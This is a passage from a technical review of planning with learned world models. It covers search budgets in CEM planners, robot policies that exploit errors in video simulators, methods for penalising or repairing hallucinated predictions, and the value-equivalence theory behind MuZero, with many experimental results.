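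The check did not significantly improve the planners with low adversarial rates, and some did worse with it. CEM with JEPA-WM, for example, fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T. On Reacher, where the sum of the actions is a weaker indicator of the movement, the check raised success only from 37% to 41%. Doubling the search on Wall to 60 rounds lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%. This could mean a long enough search exploits the check too, since the small network is also a learned model with errors.

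It would probably also miss the simplest error. The robot whose model wrongly shows a gap in the wall plans to move right, and the model predicts that it will. The actions match the predicted movement, but the robot hits the wall.

### Experiments in which more search helped

A search can also fail because it is too short to find a good plan. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a small CEM search (five rounds of 64 candidates) with the standard large one (30 rounds of 300) on 144 episodes per task. The agent either executed one plan to the end or replanned after every block of five actions.

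| Task | World model | One plan, small search | One plan, large search | Replanning, small search | Replanning, large search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 61.8% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 56.9% | 75.0% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 12.5% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 68.1% |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 16.7% | 61.8% | 41.0% | 68.8% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 27.1% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 87.5% |
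| Wall | DINO-WM | 16.0% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 72.9% |

The large search did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, the last round of the small search contained a successful plan in 26% of episodes, compared with 69% for the large search.

Zhang and Li used a copy of DINO-WM trained by the developers of JEPA-WM, and their CEM settings differed from those of Tian and colleagues. This may explain why their result for DINO-WM on Wall differs from the 39% that Tian and colleagues got from a search of the same size. For JEPA-WM on Wall, the two studies agree closely, at 74% and 71%. An experiment with only two budgets also can't show whether success peaked between them, so success may have been higher at round 15 than at round 30.

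The last rounds seem to have achieved little. After the small search on Push-T, JEPA-WM's top-rated candidate succeeded ten times as often as a random one from the same round (18.1% against 1.8%). After the large search, both succeeded 66.7% of the time. By then the candidates were very similar, and picking the one the model rated highest no longer improved the success rate.

A planner can also become stronger without searching more candidates. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, noticed that standard CEM draws the five actions in a block independently, so the actions tend to cancel out and the search explores few large movements. Their version draws one action and repeats it five times. With the same models and number of candidates, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, and success rose in all nine combinations of model and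 task. They estimate that the search caused at least 55% of the original failures.

The same change made one planner worse. Yin and colleagues also tried a planner that executes the single candidate with the best score, whereas CEM executes an average of its best candidates. With repeated actions, the single-candidate planner's successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 episodes they examined, 35% of its five-step movements were larger than any in the training data, and the typical true cost was four times the predicted cost. For CEM with repeated actions, only 0.7% of the movements were out of range. Averaging seems to protect a planner from the most extreme candidates, which are the most likely to score well because of an error.

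### How much search is enough?

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the point beyond which more search helps little. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they tested smaller search budgets and the full budget on the same episodes. They accepted the first budget that, with 95% probability, had a success rate no more than two percentage points below that of the full budget. The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search and averaged 30%.

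They then tested these budgets on 100 new episodes per combination. The smaller search did better than the full one in eight combinations, equally well in four, and worse in four. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But on Cube, all five models did two to five points better with less search, which fits the slight decline Tian and colleagues saw there.

The largest difference was on Reacher, with a model called INTACT. A search of 300 candidates succeeded in all 100 episodes, while a search of 9,000 succeeded in only 85. INTACT has a learned policy that gives CEM a good plan to start from. The longer search may have moved away from that plan, though Li and colleagues don't investigate the cause. More search did not hurt every model on Reacher. LeWM, for example, needed 80% of the full budget.

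For most of these combinations, then, success levels off with more planning instead of collapsing as it did on Wall. An engineer could cut most of the computation with little loss in success.

### One decision, three budgets

These studies all changed the whole search, so it is hard to trace a failure to any one decision. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) varied the amount of planning at a single decision in the Push-T task. The planner was a small network that repeatedly adjusts a plan to lower its predicted cost. Chen replayed the first ten commands of an episode, allowed 4, 8 or 12 adjustments at the next decision, and allowed 8 at every later decision.

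The agent was tested on eight scenes with each of two related world models, making 16 cases. It succeeded in nine cases with 4 adjustments, eight with 8, and seven with 12. No case that failed with fewer adjustments succeeded with more.

The apparent steady decline comes from two losses in the same scene, one with each model. With LeWM, the agent succeeded when 4 adjustments gave a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, but failed with 8 or 12, when the predicted cost fell to 10.3. With the other model, the agent succeeded with 8 adjustments, at a predicted cost of 21.7, but failed with 12, at 7.5.

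The experiment shows that a lower predicted cost at one decision can lead to failure when everything before it is identical, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Chen lists several possible causes, including errors in the model, a poor measure of distance to the goal, and later decisions, and says that one example can't establish a general mechanism. The planner was also weak. In a separate test, it solved 8 of 16 scenes, while LePlanner, a published alternative, solved all 16.

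### Does replanning protect the agent?

An agent that replans can see where its actions have taken it. Replanning raised success in every row of Zhang and Li's table, most on the two navigation tasks. Yin and colleagues also found that replanning raised success on Wall and PointMaze. With the standard planner, the agent had failed 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan and 33 after its third.

Replanning also hid the problem on Wall. The standard test there stops each search after ten rounds, just before plans start to get worse, and then lets the agent plan again. Tian and colleagues found that CEM reached 88% success by its second plan under those rules, and the round-trip check added only one point. On Cube, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

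Replanning helped less on Push-T, where Yin and colleagues found that three rounds of planning cut one model's failures only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. Replanning also uses more computation than a single plan, so Zhang and Li compared the two methods with the same amount for each. One search of 1,920 candidates solved 70 of 144 Push-T episodes and six searches of 320 candidates solved 52, so the extra candidates helped more than the new observations from replanning.

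Some errors persist however often the agent replans. The robot at the wall would bump into it, observe that it hadn't moved, search again with the same faulty model, and choose the same route. The humanoid that Lutter and colleagues studied replanned 50 times a second, and its planner still exploited every learned model they tried. Replanning works when a new observation takes the agent out of the region where the model is wrong. It also requires that the first mistake do no lasting damage, which is more likely in these simulations than on a road.

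Replanning can also introduce a fault. Planners often score a plan by where it ends, although the agent will execute only the first part before replanning. Vesessook and Yang report in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that scoring the end of the executed part instead fixes planning on Push-T and TwoRoom. Some failures that look like world-model errors may therefore come from scoring the plan at the wrong point.

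### When does extra search stop helping?

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for whether a planner failed because of its search or because of how its model scores plans. After a failure, the test computes the predicted cost of a plan known to work. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every recorded candidate, the planner would have picked the working plan had the search found it, and the paper calls this a search failure. If any recorded candidate has an equal or lower predicted cost, the paper calls it a scoring failure, and more search is unlikely to help.

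On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, all 67 were scoring failures. The distance-to-goal measure did not cause the Metaworld failures. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images the robot actually reached, it separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When they applied it to the model's predictions of the same images, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

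They then made the search four times larger. With DINO-WM, successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 out of 96, while successes on Metaworld fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. With JEPA-WM, successes rose from 68 to 70 on Push-T and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld. The Metaworld gain goes against the expected pattern, though it could be chance. So even where the model's predictions were the problem, the larger search mostly wasted computation but did no clear harm.

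Tasks differ in many ways, so Jia and colleagues also kept the task and planner fixed and damaged only the model, by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor with less and less precision. On Push-T, where more search had helped, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 91% at four, so the model itself became the obstacle.

The starting budget also matters, because a very small search misses most good plans and enlarging it easily improves results, as in the experiments by Zhang and Li. Once the search reliably finds good plans, the effect of searching more depends on the model's remaining errors. If these are small or affect all candidate plans alike, success levels off, as it did for most of the combinations that Li and colleagues tested. If the model strongly overrates some bad plans that the search can reach, as on Wall, success falls.

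Premise 3 therefore holds in a limited form. Longer searches do find errors that shorter ones miss, but in current models this usually does the agent little harm, and a better search often helps it more. The exceptions are hard to spot in advance. DINO-WM passed its accuracy test on Wall, its predicted costs kept improving, and it did well under the standard rules with replanning. The decline became visible only when someone ran the search for longer and executed the plans.

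## What happens when a policy is trained inside a learned simulator?

Training a policy in a learned simulator is a search for actions that score well there. Each update makes such actions more likely. After thousands of updates, the policy has learned whatever behaviour the training algorithm found, including behaviour that works only in the simulator.

For the robot whose model shows a gap in the wall, training would favour routes through the gap, much as CEM did. But unlike a planner, which starts a new search for each problem, the trained policy no longer compares alternatives, so it would drive into the wall every time in the real room.

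When a policy is trained inside a learned simulator, the search budget is the amount of simulated experience, which can be several times the amount of real data. In one experiment described below, a humanoid robot's policy was trained for four million simulated steps, or about 111 hours, in a simulator trained on 21 hours of recordings. But the policy's score is averaged over many starting positions, so training mostly rewards exploiting simulator errors that help from almost all of them.

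### Doom without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 Doom experiment had that kind of error. In the game, monsters across the room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train a model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the model by trying many random variants and moving towards the best ones.

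The model gives probabilities for several possible next images and draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely outcome, at 1 it uses the probabilities it learned, and above 1 it picks unlikely outcomes more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each policy in the real game.

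| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random actions score about 210 in the real game, so the first two policies had learned nothing useful. They needed little clever search to score well in the simulator. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, because shooting was never the most likely next event, so almost any policy would have scored well. Ha and Schmidhuber saw a better example of a policy finding an error in earlier attempts, when the agent moved in a way that kept fireballs from forming.

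Randomness brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks that depend on one exact response from the simulator unreliable, so the policy gained more from learning to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the policy scored higher there than in training. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the policy learned less. Simulated scores fell as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not have picked 1.15 from those scores and had to test the policies in the real game.

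### A box that jumps into the hand

Robot simulators in 2026 are far larger, but policies still find errors in them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Their simulator is a video model with 1.4 billion parameters that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each command.

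The policy exploited at least two errors in the simulator. In one, it moved the empty hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The first error would make sense if most recordings of a hand in that pose show it holding the box, though the paper doesn't trace the cause.

Amigo and colleagues used the cheating policies to repair the simulator:

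1. They trained a policy in the simulator until it earned a high reward by exploiting an error.
2. They ran that policy on the real robot, where the trick failed, and recorded what happened.
3. They retrained the simulator on the old and new recordings together.
4. They trained a new policy in the repaired simulator and looked for the next trick.

They ran this loop seven times. Each round added between 11 minutes and an hour of recordings, for a total of 4.4 hours on top of 16.5 hours of general play. In the examples they show, the repaired simulator no longer makes the box jump or slide by itself.

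The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot, and a policy that imitated human demonstrations lifted it in 7. These trials compare training methods, so they don't show how much the repairs contributed.

They do give some evidence about stronger searches. Amigo and colleagues also trained policies in the same simulators with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO learned more slowly, even though it used about six times as many simulated steps on the box task, and its policy lifted the real box once in ten attempts. On two other tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and pushing a cube into a goal, the more efficient method succeeded in nine of ten real attempts on each, while PPO succeeded in one and four respectively. So with a fairly accurate simulator, the better optimiser also produced policies that worked better on the real robot.

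When the team replaced the video model with a much smaller, less accurate one, even the better optimiser produced policies that failed every real attempt on all three tasks. On the box task, the small model's repeated predictions also varied far too little for the size of its errors. The team calls it "confidently wrong". Drawing several futures, as in Doom, gives little protection with such a model, because they all contain much the same mistake.

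### When exploiting the simulator does little harm

A policy can exploit flaws in its simulator and still work on a real robot. Yin, Mei and colleagues (*PlayWorld*, 2026) let a robot arm play with bowls, blocks and a towel for 30 hours, often without supervision, while a vision-language model suggested tasks. They trained a video simulator on the recordings, then used it to further train policies that had learned from ten or fewer demonstrations. They tested each version of the policies in 20 trials on the real arm. Training in the simulator raised success rates there by up to 65%.

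They repeated this with a simulator trained on human demonstrations. Demonstrators mostly succeed, so the training data contained few failures, and the simulator often predicted success after a missed grasp. Training the policy in this simulator helped less. As the policy exploited the false successes, training became unstable and real success rates fell.

Even so, in several runs with the weaker simulators, the policy learned actions that earned a high imagined reward but made no sense in reality, and it often still did well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that many of these tricks were harmless there because they were responses to imagined situations that never arise in reality. The G1's trick did hurt its real performance, because it replaced the grasp, which the real task requires.

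The paper also reports the opposite: some policies got worse on the real robot with long training while their imagined results kept improving. Premise 3 predicts this pattern, with training time as the search budget. But the paper gives no numbers for either observation, so we can't tell which is more common. It recommends stopping training when real trials stop improving, or keeping the policy close to the one it started from. The PlayWorld method already did some of the latter by leaving the original policy unchanged and training only a small network to choose the random input from which that policy generates its actions.

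Dreamer 4, the agent presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), relies on a similar restraint. It learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings of human play, without practising in the game. Its policy starts as an imitation of the human players, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that imitation while it trains in the simulator. It therefore spends most of its time in situations like those in the recordings, where the simulator is most accurate. It reached diamonds in under 1% of its attempts, but a diamond takes a long series of correct steps, so much of what it learned in the simulator must hold in the real game. The restraint also limits how far the agent can improve on the people it learned from. Amigo and colleagues based their G1 simulator on Dreamer 4's design but trained the policy from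 scratch, without any imitation, which may be why it found such crude tricks.

### Marking and correcting the simulator's mistakes

Another approach leaves the policy free and tries to reduce the reward for imagined events that look wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, first had their simulator predict the results of recorded actions and measured how far each short predicted clip differed from the real recording. They then trained a second network to estimate this mismatch from the predicted clip and the actions, so that it also works when no recording exists. Its score H runs from 0 for a faithful clip to 1 for a badly hallucinated one, and the policy receives

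reward × (1 − αH)

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Chen and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. It succeeded 48.7% of the time before training in the learned simulator, 60.9% after training there with ordinary rewards, and 63.7% after training with the reduced rewards. Most of the gain therefore came from training in the flawed simulator, even with ordinary rewards. The 60.9% figure comes from their reproduction of an earlier method, WoVR (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They say the full method also updates the simulator as the policy changes, but they left that part out, so the full version might have done better. On two tasks with a real G1 robot, the three policies succeeded in 27, 29 and 32 of 40 attempts, and the difference between the last two is too small to show which policy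 is better.

The penalty is mild. With α at 0.3, the value used for the 63.7% result, a completely hallucinated success still receives 70% of the full reward, while a real failure receives nothing. A policy that can't yet do the task therefore still gains by exploiting the simulator's errors. Raising α to 1 increased success on one group of tasks from 61.6% to 66.2%, but 0.3 worked best on the other two groups, perhaps because a strong penalty also discards imagined experience that is flawed but useful.

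The network detected hallucinations well on 50 clips, 18 of which human judges had marked as hallucinated, with an AUROC of 0.94. But these clips showed predictions for recorded actions. A policy that gets more reward when the detector misses a hallucination may find ones it misses, much as CEM found bad plans that Tian and colleagues' warning scores failed to flag.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct the simulator directly, without any new recordings. They show a judge several imagined results of the same action and ask which is the most realistic. For a single step, the model's probability of agreeing with the judge is

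p(chosen result) / (p(chosen result) + p(rejected result))

where p is the probability that the model gives each result. If the robot's model gives 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to stopping, it has a 10% chance of agreeing with a judge who picks stopping. Training raises that figure by making stopping more likely. RENEW, their full method, asks mostly about situations in which several copies of the model disagree.

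In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 answers to RENEW's questions raised the share of correct predictions from 84–88% to 94–97%, compared with 90–93% when the questions were about random situations. The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. RENEW also needed many answers. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 is at least four for every prediction the model has to make. The experiment measured accuracy and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model exploits its errors less. If every copy of the model predicts a gap in the wall, RENEW will seldom ask about it.

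### Failures that nobody can afford to collect

The G1 team could run a policy that exploited the simulator's flaws because the only result was a missed grasp. The repair loop needs failures that someone notices, that do little damage, and that leave the robot and its surroundings in a state where it can try again. A missed grasp meets all three conditions. But if a policy slowly wears out a joint, the damage may go unnoticed for weeks, and if a car hits a pedestrian, the scene can't be reset for another attempt.

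*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to get round this problem in driving. Its system plans while it drives instead of training a policy in imagination, but its world model needs the same missing data. Logs of competent driving contain few crashes, and engineers can't cause them on public roads, so the team staged them in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. Thirteen partly trained drivers made their own mistakes, and scripts made a good driver brake late, but only when it could still have stopped in time. A crash ended the episode, and an expert program labelled every situation with the action it would have taken. The resulting dataset has 22 million steps and about 30,600 collisions.

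The world model then kept learning from the system's own driving, still in CARLA. This mostly helped in the situations the new data came from. It cut collisions with vehicles from 28.3 to 20.6 per 100 km and collisions with pedestrians from 12.7 to 8.8. The overall driving score rose in the towns where the system had practised, but not in two towns where it had never driven. Adding 6.5 million steps, many of them with pedestrians stepping into the road, brought pedestrian collisions down to 5.5.

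The staged crashes also helped a policy trained inside a learned world model. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an earlier member of the Dreamer family, on the same recordings without letting it practise in CARLA. It scored 0.82 on the test routes, against 0.80 for SAFER, a difference that could be chance, and it hit pedestrians less often. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, a program placed an opposing car where it was likely to cause a crash. DreamerV3 crashed in 44% of those scenarios, against 31% for SAFER. All these tests took place in simulators. Staging crashes in a hand-built simulator therefore shifts part of the problem to that simulator, which can also be wrong about real roads.

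More crash data doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise the crashes its own planner causes. SAFER includes a network that estimates the risk of a collision over the next 1.6 seconds. In replays of recorded crashes, the network estimated a risk above 50% in 95–97% of them from one second before impact. The final system had 67 collisions with vehicles and pedestrians while moving, and the estimate rose above 50% before only 4% of the vehicle collisions and 5% of the pedestrian ones. These results aren't directly comparable, because the replayed crashes came from the training data, and because the planner avoids plans that look risky, which leaves mostly crashes whose risk the network underestimated. Its estimates were still usually higher before these crashes than in ordinary driving, but far too low to trigger an alarm set at 50%.

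Researchers can also use a learned simulator to search for a policy's failures. A video model of this kind turns random noise into a predicted future, so different noise gives a different future. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the noise until a vision-language model judges that a named accident, such as coffee beans spilling, has happened. It keeps the noise statistically ordinary so that the video stays plausible. This search works against the policy by looking for unlucky outcomes that its actions would allow. It raised the share of possible failures that the simulator revealed from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoid those failures raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

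Such a search requires no crashes, but it can only find accidents to which the model already assigns some probability. It would reveal that a bag dropped from a height might spill, but it would miss the robot's collision with the wall, because that robot's model assigns no probability to the way being blocked. Someone still has to let the robot drive into the wall once and record what happens.

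## Are MuZero-style models more exposed to this failure?

MuZero trains on games it plays using its own search, so if the search picks a bad move because the model overrates it, the bad result goes into the training data. This should make MuZero less exposed to model exploitation than a planner whose model was trained once on a fixed dataset.

MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and good moves, not the state of the world. Such a model can be accurate for the agent's usual behaviour and badly wrong elsewhere, and people can't easily see what it is predicting. In experiments, MuZero has handled long searches well in board games but less well in some video games. It also relies heavily on a learned tendency to favour familiar moves.

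### Three networks and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level and has the rules built in. MuZero has no built-in rules to search with. It uses three neural networks instead:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
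- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state, estimates its value, and gives each possible action a probability. These probabilities are the policy prior.

To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its starting point, and runs the dynamics network through the actions that it actually played. At each step k it compares its predictions with what happened, and training reduces the total error:

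loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0 to K

Training also slightly penalizes large network weights. Schrittwieser and colleagues set K to 5. The reward target is the reward MuZero observed. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after. The policy target is the share of its simulations that the search spent on each action, so the prior learns to imitate the search.

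The loss never compares the hidden state with the environment's real state. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

When MuZero chooses a move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search over hidden states. At each state in the tree, a simulation follows the action with the highest score:

Q + c × P × √(N_all) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the action's probability under the policy prior. N is the number of simulations that took this action, and N_all is the number that took any action from this state. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The prior therefore matters most for actions that the search has rarely tried.

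### What the model has to get right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theory of models like this. It starts from a set of policies and a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. For a policy π and a function v, we can calculate this quantity in each state s:

(T_π v)(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)]

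Here the agent follows π for one step, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment for those policies and functions if the two produce the same result for every combination of policy, function and state.

Adding policies or functions makes the test harder to pass. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model passes. With smaller sets, many wrong models pass too, and an engineer can choose one that is easier to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a "task-relevant misspecification", a model that predicts value correctly even where it mispredicts what the agent will observe.

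Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped the set of functions in a second paper, *Proper Value Equivalence*. A model now passes if it gives every policy in the set its true value in every state. Even when the set contains all policies, some wrong models can pass. In one of their examples, an agent moves through four rooms on a grid. The model predicts diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow, but its errors balance out, so it still gives every policy the right value.

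In principle, a planner can't exploit a value-equivalent model in which every policy has its true value, because the model ranks all policies correctly and so contains no value inversion. This is true however wrong the model's transitions are, even though the safe horizon, which depends on the worst transition error, might be only a step or two.

The guarantee covers only the policies in the set, and MuZero's set is very small. Grimm and colleagues showed that, for a simplified version of MuZero's loss and under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing the loss limits the model's error for a single policy, the one that collects the data. They also pointed out that leaving out even one policy can be harmful, since it may be the best one.

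Suppose the robot whose model shows a gap in the wall has always driven through the door. Its model gives that policy exactly the right value, 0.53, because the policy never tries the gap. The model is therefore value-equivalent for the only policy the robot has used, but a planner that considers other policies will still find the false shortcut and its predicted value of 0.81.

Training the model on a larger set of policies should help. Grimm and colleagues stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict their values as well, which slightly improved the median score on 57 Atari games.

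### Away from familiar behaviour

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly accuracy falls when an agent departs from its usual behaviour. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout.

The first test used the policy that had collected the data. The models predicted this policy's rewards almost perfectly over the shortest horizons, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, five steps in Breakout and ten in the other tasks. So the models were not fully value-equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

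Next they listed every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, and sorted the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three tasks, the model's value error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

He and colleagues also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies, and found large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A planner with such a model may overlook a better policy because the model underestimates its value, so these errors can limit an agent's improvement as well as mislead it.

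Finally, they tested whether the agents could plan without the policy prior. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so the result would depend mainly on the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, though far less well than the same search with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

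With the prior restored, planning in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander did better than the prior alone, but the gain was again much smaller than with the true simulator. In Breakout, more simulations improved the result, but planning never did better than the prior alone.

The free search was a harsh test. In Lunar Lander, the simulated futures could run for 128 steps, although the model had trained on stretches of ten. The tests by He and colleagues also measured how large the value errors were, but not whether the values were too high or too low. The search may have failed because large errors in both directions hid the good plans, which is a different problem from choosing plans because they are overrated. Either way, a planner can't rely on this kind of model for plans that depart from familiar behaviour.

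### The policy prior as a defence

The prior protects MuZero because it imitates the agent's past behaviour, for which the model has data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found smaller value errors in simulated futures when the search used the prior than when it didn't. The penalty that keeps Dreamer 4 close to human play works similarly.

This protection weakens as the search gets longer. Suppose an action has a prior probability of 1% and the search hasn't tried it yet. Its Q is 0, so its whole score comes from the second term of the scoring formula. After 50 simulations from the same state, that term is about 0.09, and the search will ignore the action if another has clearly better results. After 10,000 simulations, an untried action would score about 1.7. Average results only go up to 1, so the search must have tried the action by then. If the model overrates it, its Q is high and it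 attracts many more simulations.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the prior in another way. They replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior probability. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the true simulator and the value network was the only learned part left. The prior therefore also steers the search away from actions whose value estimates are wrong.

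More recent work on simulated robots provides similar evidence. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts from a learned policy and uses its dynamics model only to learn better features. The planner lowered the agent's score on 16 of 17 tasks. Yet MR.Q's model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a similar agent that benefits from the same planner on most of those tasks.

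Chang and colleagues traced the harm to the value estimates. The agent had learned them for actions its policy would choose, and they were too high for many of the actions the planner chose instead. Training ten value networks and using the lowest estimate reduced the problem. On a set of humanoid tasks that require hands, the improved planner's average score was 0.58, compared with 0.38 for the original planner and 0.31 without planning. On another set, the improved planner scored 0.81, still slightly below the 0.84 that MR.Q achieved without planning.

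Unlike MuZero, both agents train their dynamics models to predict the features of the next state. The result still matters for MuZero because MuZero also searches with a value network trained on its own behaviour. A more accurate dynamics model would not correct that network's errors.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

The best evidence against the worry comes from the original paper. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go program up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. It kept getting stronger, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. A search budget a hundred times larger revealed no error in the learned rules that hurt its play. (These tests needn't have reached the blind spots that researchers later found in Go value networks.)

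In Atari, longer searches helped much less. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the model is less accurate there than in Go. Hamrick and colleagues later extended the comparison, and so did *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), which used much smaller networks.

| Study | Games | Simulations per move in training | Effect of longer searches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
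| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Stronger play, up to about 100 times the training budget |
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | 50 | Better up to about 100 simulations, then level, with a slight fall |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Seven tasks, including Ms. Pacman and a box-pushing puzzle | 10 to 50 | At 625 simulations, a median of 4.7 percentage points below the usual score |
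| Guei and colleagues | Small-board Go and Gomoku (five in a row) | 16 | Stronger play |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | 18 | No change |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout and Ms. Pacman | 18 | Worse play after thousands of simulations |

Outside board games, then, very long searches often did some harm, but nothing here resembles CEM's collapse on the Wall task.

One reason is that the agents had little need to search after training, because the policy prior had already learned most of the improvements search could provide. Hamrick and colleagues found that agents that searched only during training still achieved 90% of MuZero's full score. In the seven tasks in the table, searching after training added 7.4 percentage points, and even planning with the true simulator at larger budgets added only about two more.

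Unfamiliar situations were harder for the agents, which Hamrick and colleagues trained on a set of mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and tested on new ones. Scores with the learned model rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply, while scores with the true simulator began to fall only at 3,125. The model's errors therefore made the decline start much earlier, although errors in the value network and the prior would eventually have caused one anyway.

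Tree search also has some protection because it rates a move by the average of all the simulations that passed through it. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, the model's value predictions become less accurate further into an imagined game, but they seem to err in both directions. An average over 15 steps was much closer to the truth than a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors were consistently in one direction.

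That difference limits the protection. Guei and colleagues argue mathematically that long searches still find the best move, provided the average error shrinks towards zero. Errors that scatter in both directions meet this condition, but a consistent overestimate doesn't. If the model always wrongly predicts a gap in the wall, averaging a thousand simulations that pass through it still gives the wrong answer.

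MuZero's way of collecting data should remove many errors of that kind. If MuZero controlled the robot, it would drive into the wall, receive no reward, and train on the result. This is like the repair loop for the G1 robot's simulator, except that it runs continuously and a failure only means a lost game. But it takes many failures, and the main Atari results used 20 billion frames of play, which nobody could collect with a real robot. The correction also covers only the moves that MuZero tries in training. A much longer search after training can reach moves that the training search never chose, and if the networks no longer learn, MuZero can repeat the same mistake.

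### When the loss prefers a wrong model

Some MuZero-style models may remain inaccurate even with unlimited data. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one if the model is stochastic, meaning it draws the next state at random from several possibilities.

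Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0, so it is worth 5 on average. In training, the model draws a next state, and the loss compares its value with the value of the state that really followed. The true model draws the two states equally often, but its draw differs from the real outcome half the time. Each mismatch is an error of 10, so the average squared error is 50.

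A model that always predicts a state worth 4 is wrong by 6 half the time and by 4 the other half, so its average squared error is only 26. Training therefore favors this model, although it undervalues the action and never predicts the bad outcome. If the model could represent a state worth exactly 5, always predicting that state would have an even lower error and would give the right average. The damage therefore depends on which predictions the model can make.

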